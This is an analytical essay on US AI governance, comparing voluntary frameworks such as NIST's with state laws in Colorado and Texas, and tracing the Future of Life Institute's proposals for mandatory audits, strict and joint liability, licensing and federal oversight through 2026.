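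In May 2026, before these duties were due to begin on 30 June, the state repealed and replaced the act. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), names no risk management framework. It relies on telling people when an automated system influences a decision about them, and on letting them correct their data and ask for human review. Shook, Hardy & Bacon notes in *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* that the affirmative defences have also gone, and argues that companies need them less now that their duties are clearer. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the state removed important safety and testing requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) points out that the new law applies to decisions made from 1 January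 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it.

Texas does have a defence, in force since 1 January 2026. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a company that substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework is not liable for a violation, but only if it discovers the violation through an internal review.

The Texas law gives companies a real but fairly small incentive to follow NIST. A company that finds a violation through testing or a customer complaint has a defence without following NIST. Most of the law's bans on private companies cover intentional conduct, such as building a system to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully, so a careless company faces little risk. A company also gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. If it can't fix the violation, the penalty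 is $80,000 to $200,000, which is a minor expense for a large developer.

Texas also tied its defence to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, so if NIST changes the profile, it changes what companies must do to rely on the defence, without a vote in the state legislature.

Other states use recognised standards more loosely. Fryc reports that California requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose whether and how far they incorporate such standards, and that New York has a similar rule. Montana requires deployers in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that takes outside standards into account. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect companies that follow standards from some product liability lawsuits.

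Fryc also argues that courts can treat the Framework as evidence of reasonable care even where no statute mentions it, which would confirm Gutierrez's remark about damages. Courts do accept industry standards as evidence, but the two decisions Fryc quotes on this point involve a school district and a cruise line, so they support the prediction only by analogy.

### Insurers, conferences and customers

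There is less to report on the other three incentives. According to an opinion piece in CDO Magazine, insurers covering company directors have begun to consider AI governance when they assess a client, and several have signalled that it will affect premiums. FLI hoped for this kind of pressure, but an opinion piece is weak evidence, and an insurer can ask about AI governance without offering better terms to companies that use NIST's Framework.

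No major AI conference appears to have made compliance a condition of submission. The comparison with stem cell research was always a little strained, because stem cell scientists depend on journals for their careers, while an AI company can release a product without publishing a paper. A conference rule would also apply to university researchers, many of whom never deploy a system and would have little use for much of the Framework.

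Consumer pressure works only if customers know what the Framework is, and many companies don't. Dataversity reports that only 14% of a group of smaller organisations were familiar with standards like it. In *The AI Governance Gap*, a larger survey by the American Arbitration Association, nearly nine in ten organisations had a formal governance framework of some kind, but only about one in five said it worked. Gutierrez and Marchant found the same problem in their database, where organisations published programmes far more often than ways to carry them out. None of these survey figures measures how many organisations use NIST's Framework, or whether those that do cause less harm.

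### Whether voluntary rules delay binding ones

The main criticism of soft law is that it can take the place of better rules. A government can publish guidelines and say it has acted, and companies can point to their principles when someone proposes a law. Gutierrez's research gives this criticism some support, since one of the three reasons he gives for complying with soft law is to dissuade the authorities from passing hard law.

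Marchant replies that the better alternative is often unavailable because AI changes faster than legislatures can act, which he calls the pacing problem. He recalls people insisting some fifteen years earlier that only hard law was acceptable for nanotechnology, yet in 2021 the United States still had no hard law specific to it. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, he describes soft law as a "second-best approach". He and Gutierrez also argue that soft law can come before hard law or work alongside it, for instance when courts hold companies liable for ignoring principles established in their industry.

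Marchant's account of nanotechnology doesn't rule out the possibility that voluntary measures kept Congress from passing a law by making the issue seem less urgent. His reply is more convincing for the Framework, because Congress had asked only for a voluntary guide. It is weaker when a legislature is considering a binding bill and companies offer voluntary standards as a reason to reject it.

Marchant concedes that soft law works best when companies gain from following it, and that AI often requires them to act against their own interests, such as by giving up profitable ways of manipulating people. FLI's proposal on AI loyalty is a good example, because a company that profits from a conflict of interest has a reason to preserve the conflict. None of the four incentives in the January 2023 statement looks strong enough to outweigh a large profit, and three months later FLI published a policy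 brief calling for binding rules.

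## Liability, mandatory audits and federal oversight

Gutierrez was fairly optimistic about existing US law when he reviewed it as a fellow at Arizona State. FLI was much less optimistic in its April 2023 policy brief, which called for mandatory audits, a national AI agency and strict liability, under which a party is legally responsible for harm even if it was not careless.

### Fifty gaps in US law

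A regulatory gap is a situation in which existing law does not adequately deal with what a technology makes possible. In vitro fertilisation caused one, because a child could now have different birth and biological mothers. Gutierrez searched four academic databases for gaps that AI causes in the United States, and reported the results in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Pushing the Boundaries of U.S. Regulation*, which he published under both surnames, as Gutierrez Gaviria (2022). The search produced 5,240 candidates, and he kept the 241 relevant ones, the latest from February 2018.

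He found fifty existing or future gaps and summarised them in Brookings' *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?*, using four categories adapted from the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses.

| Type of gap | Share | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 42% | It is unclear how existing law classifies the technology | US officials and scholars disagree about whether some American weapons count as autonomous |
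| Targeting | 26% | A law covers a technology it shouldn't, or misses one it should cover | Colorado's drunk-driving law may apply to someone riding in a self-driving car |
| Obsolescence | 20% | A law no longer does its job | California's insurance discount rewards safe drivers, even if their cars do the driving |
| Novelty | 12% | The government has to respond to a new kind of behaviour | The Food and Drug Administration can't easily run a standard trial of a diagnostic algorithm that keeps learning |

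In the Colorado example, if a drunk person rides home in a fully autonomous car and it malfunctions and kills someone, the law may treat the passenger as an impaired driver. Legislators could fix this by changing who counts as the driver, but they would still have to decide who is financially liable for the death.

Gutierrez concluded that most gaps did not require new regulation, and that few if any required an overhaul of government. He thought officials could adapt existing policies to address even the novel ones. But he warned that future uses of AI "may tell a different story".

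His count doesn't measure how serious each gap is, so a gap that affects a few drivers counts the same as one that affects everyone. It also depends on what scholars had noticed by early 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. The review is therefore better evidence about self-driving cars and medical software than about the general-purpose systems that worried FLI in 2023.

### What FLI asked for in April 2023

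On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter asking AI labs to halt their largest and most dangerous experiments for at least six months. Three weeks later, FLI's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) made seven recommendations to governments.

FLI objected that the Framework lets organisations "accept" risks they create for society. Suppose a company expects to earn $5 million from a system that has a 1% chance of doing $1 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $10 million, twice what the company gains, but the company may accept the risk if it won't have to pay for the damage. FLI didn't mention that NIST tells organisations to stop work when a danger is catastrophic, but its complaint is mostly fair because each organisation decides for itself whether a danger is catastrophic.

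FLI wanted accredited outside auditors to certify a system before release if it was general-purpose, took a lot of computing power to train, or was likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. It based this proposal on the EU's "conformity assessment", a check that a high-risk product meets set standards. Developers would have to show that they had taken appropriate measures against risk, and disclose any remaining risk "deemed tolerable". So a company could still release a system with some risk, but could no longer decide alone whether that risk was acceptable.

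FLI also proposed that companies complete a risk assessment before getting access to large amounts of specialised computing power to train models. Governments can measure computing power fairly easily, and only a few companies supply the advanced chips. Suppliers and cloud providers would have to verify their customers' identities, and chips would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs.

FLI endorsed a blueprint for a national agency by the economist Anton Korinek. The agency would decide which advanced systems to oversee, order impact assessments, act on the risks they revealed and publish the lessons. FLI noted that Representative Ted Lieu had announced legislation for a non-partisan AI commission, intended to lead to a regulator, and said such efforts needed to move faster. The commission would have been only a first step, since it would not have had the powers in Korinek's blueprint.

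The brief also proposed making AI loyalty, which FLI had failed to get into the Framework, a legal requirement. At a minimum, companies would have to tell users about conflicts of interest, such as when a chatbot favours a certain airline. A lawyer or financial adviser who relied on AI would have to show beyond reasonable doubt that the system met a human professional's duties of loyalty and care. This is the standard of proof for a criminal conviction, and it would probably rule out most current systems.

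### Who pays when a company goes bankrupt

FLI proposed strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems and of systems likely to perform critical functions. It also proposed joint and several liability for developers and deployers (companies that put a developer's system to use) whenever the developer had explicitly or implicitly authorised the deployment. An injured party could then recover the whole loss from any one of them.

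Suppose a small company builds a medication-dosing app on a large developer's general-purpose model. The app gives patients the wrong doses and causes $10 million of harm. The small company goes bankrupt and has no assets or insurance, but the developer can afford to pay.

| Rule | What the patients must prove | Developer pays | Patients' uncovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with only the app company careless | Causation and the app company's carelessness | $0 | $10 million |
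| Negligence, with the developer 40% to blame and paying only its own share | Causation and both companies' carelessness | $4 million | $6 million |
| FLI's rule | Causation | $10 million | $0 |

Under FLI's rule, the developer could ask the app company to reimburse part of the $10 million, but here it would get nothing. The developer, rather than the patients, bears the risk that its customer goes bankrupt. Some states already apply joint and several liability to negligence. In those states, the patients could recover the full amount from the developer if they proved that both companies were careless.

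In a later paper, *Turning Vision into Action* (2024), the Future of Life Institute argued that victims can rarely work out which company in a complicated supply chain was at fault. It said the companies should divide the cost among themselves after the victim has been compensated, because they know far more about each other's roles.

LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer for policymakers, recommends identifying the actor best positioned to prevent a harm. That will often be the developer, who knows how the model was trained and tested. But in the dosing example, the app company chose the medical use and should know more about drugs. The case for making the developer pay is stronger if it approved the app than if it only sold general access to the model. FLI didn't explain which of these counts as implicit authorisation.

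### A definition Gutierrez helped write

FLI's liability rule depends on what counts as a general-purpose AI system. In the brief, FLI defined this as a system that can do, or be adapted to do, a range of distinct tasks, including some it was not specifically trained for. A footnote links the definition to an earlier paper on the research-sharing site SSRN.

That paper is by Gutierrez and several colleagues. In November 2023, *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (Fernandez, 2023) used exactly the same definition and credited it to the published version, "A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems", which lists Gutierrez as first author, followed by FLI's Anthony Aguirre and Risto Uuk. Gutierrez therefore helped write the definition that would determine who is strictly liable, though this doesn't show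 that he supported strict liability.

The definition has no minimum size. A small language model that runs on a laptop can translate, summarise and write code, so its developer could be strictly liable under the brief. Fernandez excluded the smallest systems by adding a threshold of 10²³ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps used to train a model).

### Contracts that pass the risk on

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) best evidence that developers avoid responsibility is *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023), a survey of contracts. FLI wrote it for the debate over the EU AI Act, where some people wanted to regulate only the companies at the end of the supply chain, expecting them to demand safety guarantees from developers. FLI checked the terms of use of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI to see whether they offered any.

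All five provided their services "as is", disclaimed warranties and refused liability for most types of damages. Four capped their liability at $200 or less, or at the price the customer had paid. (FLI's text gives the cap for all five, but its table marks only four.) Some also included indemnities, which require the customer to cover the developer's costs if someone else sues. Four had an indemnity for cases where the customer broke the terms, and Anthropic's covered essentially any claim related to a business's access to its models.

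These contracts don't bind an injured patient who never signed them, but they can undo the effect of joint liability between the companies. If the dosing-app company were solvent and had signed a broad indemnity, the developer could pay the patients $10 million and then demand the full amount from that company.

The survey shows that small customers got little protection from standard terms in 2023. It doesn't cover contracts that large customers negotiated privately, and FLI acknowledged that consumer law in some places overrides such terms. FLI later proposed a remedy in the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for US states drafted by Tsalidis (2026). It would void any contract that required another party to indemnify a developer of the most advanced AI for liability under the act.

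### Objections to strict liability

Strict liability may discourage useful products because even a careful developer has to pay for accidents. FLI said in the brief that liability should impose a cost for "failing to exercise necessary diligence", but negligence law already does that, so this isn't a reason to prefer strict liability.

Fernandez gives a better argument. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so it has little reason to release fewer risky systems. Strict liability gives it that reason and spares judges from deciding how much care is enough for a technology that even experts struggle to explain. But developers don't collect all the benefits of their products, which weakens the argument. If a medical model saves lives but its developer earns only a small fee, full liability for the model's errors could keep it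 off the market.

Open models raise a different problem, because a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can't supervise its users or take the model back. Fernandez treats this as a reason for liability, since anyone can also remove the safeguards, but would allow some exemptions, such as for purely academic use. Still, a nonprofit that gives a model away has no sales revenue to pay for insurance.

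In the 2026 model bill, Tsalidis limits liability for open models to "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm within five years of release, and exempts accredited universities. This is a reasonable compromise, but courts would have to decide what was foreseeable, which brings back some of the uncertainty that strict liability should remove.

Strict liability also requires victims to prove causation. If a chatbot gives an attacker information that is also in a library, victims may find it hard to show that the chatbot made any difference. Fernandez argues that claimants should not have to explain how a system's technical features led to the damage. That would help a patient who has a record of being given the wrong dose. It would help much less with the aggregate risks FLI had described to NIST, such as political polarisation, where no one can easily identify the victims or say what would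 have happened otherwise.

No developer could pay the full cost of the largest disasters. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage and its developer is worth $100 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic AI risk, told Canadian legislators that liability can be useful but doesn't resolve his "big-picture concerns", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. These limits of liability are a good argument for FLI's combination of liability with audits, which can stop a dangerous release before anyone is hurt.

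### FLI's later requests to the federal government

In February 2024, FLI responded to two agencies. Its *FLI Response to NIST* (2024) repeated the complaint about acceptable risk and asked for minimum criteria for unacceptable risks. FLI also wanted NIST to evaluate companies independently and certify those that complied with the Framework. FLI said developers should bear most of the responsibility and again supported "strict, joint and several liability".

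In *FLI Response to OMB* (2024), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) advised the White House budget office on the government's own use of AI. FLI asked agencies to let the public comment on their risk limits, and to set those limits before testing a system so that they couldn't relax them later. It also wanted the office to turn its recommendations on buying AI into requirements, and proposed a single body to coordinate AI oversight across the government.

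That June, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) responded to a Senate working group's AI roadmap with a much more detailed plan. FLI proposed that developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems obtain a licence before release, and that independent auditors have the power to block the release. It suggested that a new federal authority could start inside the Department of Energy or the Department of Commerce.

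FLI based its case for strict liability on the existing legal category of "abnormally dangerous activity". An activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common use. FLI argued that experts had foreseen catastrophic harm and that only a few companies could train the most advanced models. Many people use those models, so the argument about common use works only if a court treats training as the relevant activity.

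FLI narrowed its proposals on strict liability over time:

| FLI paper | Developers who would be strictly liable | Harm covered |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 brief | Those of any general-purpose system, or of systems for critical functions | Harm to individuals, property, communities and society |
| June 2024 Senate paper | Those of general-purpose systems trained with more than about 10²⁵ operations, or equally capable | Harm in general |
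| July 2026 model state bill | Those of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and capable of catastrophic harm | Catastrophic harm only |

Under the June 2024 paper's proposal, developers of models trained with about 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations would have to prove that they had taken reasonable care. The 2026 bill applies only if AI kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, does more than $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. The patients in the $10 million example would therefore have to rely on other law.

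FLI also changed its position on deployers. In 2023 it wanted them to share liability with developers, but its summary of the model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), lists them as exempt. Only developers of the most advanced models would be jointly and severally liable. The bill turns FLI's older concept of aggregate risk into a liability rule. It adds up deaths and injuries from all of a developer's models over twelve months, so 100 separate deaths could count as a catastrophe.

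*Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025), submitted to the Trump administration, had a different emphasis. Van Beek, FLI's chief government affairs officer, asked for a moratorium on systems that could escape human control, mandatory off-switches and a whistleblower programme. Liability and third-party audits are not among the main proposals. Van Beek presented loss of control as a threat to the president's power, probably to suit the intended reader, but FLI had already asked NIST for strict controls on self-improving AI in 2021.

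In 2026, the main dispute in Congress was whether federal law should override state AI laws. In March, the Future of Life Institute (2026) dismissed the White House's legislative recommendations as "just another handout to Big Tech". In June, a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but that their draft would also override state laws.

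Two days after Stan's report, FLI and 19 other organisations sent senators a letter, published by ARI (2026), one of the signatories. They asked for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits, and said states should be free to go further than federal law. The letter doesn't mention liability, but FLI's model bill is for state legislatures, so a broad federal override of state law could make the bill useless.

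Other supporters of regulation face the same trade-off. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of the most advanced AI, but judged the bill harmful overall as written because it would override too many state laws.

### Whether binding rules conflict with soft law

FLI's case for binding rules mostly follows from the limits of soft law that Gutierrez and Marchant had already described. Audits and liability are for cases where a company profits from putting other people at risk and so gains little by following voluntary rules.

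Binding rules can also make voluntary ones more effective. Gutierrez says fear of hard law is one reason organisations follow soft law, so a serious bill in Congress gives companies more reason to use the Framework. Auditors also need standards to check against, and NIST could write them.

Strict liability conflicts with Gutierrez's earlier suggestion that the Framework might give companies legal protection in court. Under strict liability, a developer has to pay even if it followed every recommendation, and in the model bill Tsalidis states explicitly that compliance with industry practice makes no difference. The developer would still have a reason to follow the Framework if doing so prevented accidents, but not if it only produced evidence of good behaviour.

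The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) position conflicts less with Gutierrez's review of US law than it first appears to. In its June 2024 paper, FLI accepted that existing regulators could oversee specialised systems, such as those for financial evaluation, perhaps with "some tweaks". It also wanted to extend an old rule, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which fits Gutierrez's recommendation to adapt existing law. Licensing and a new federal authority go well beyond what he thought necessary, but FLI wanted them for general-purpose systems, which the research he reviewed barely covered.
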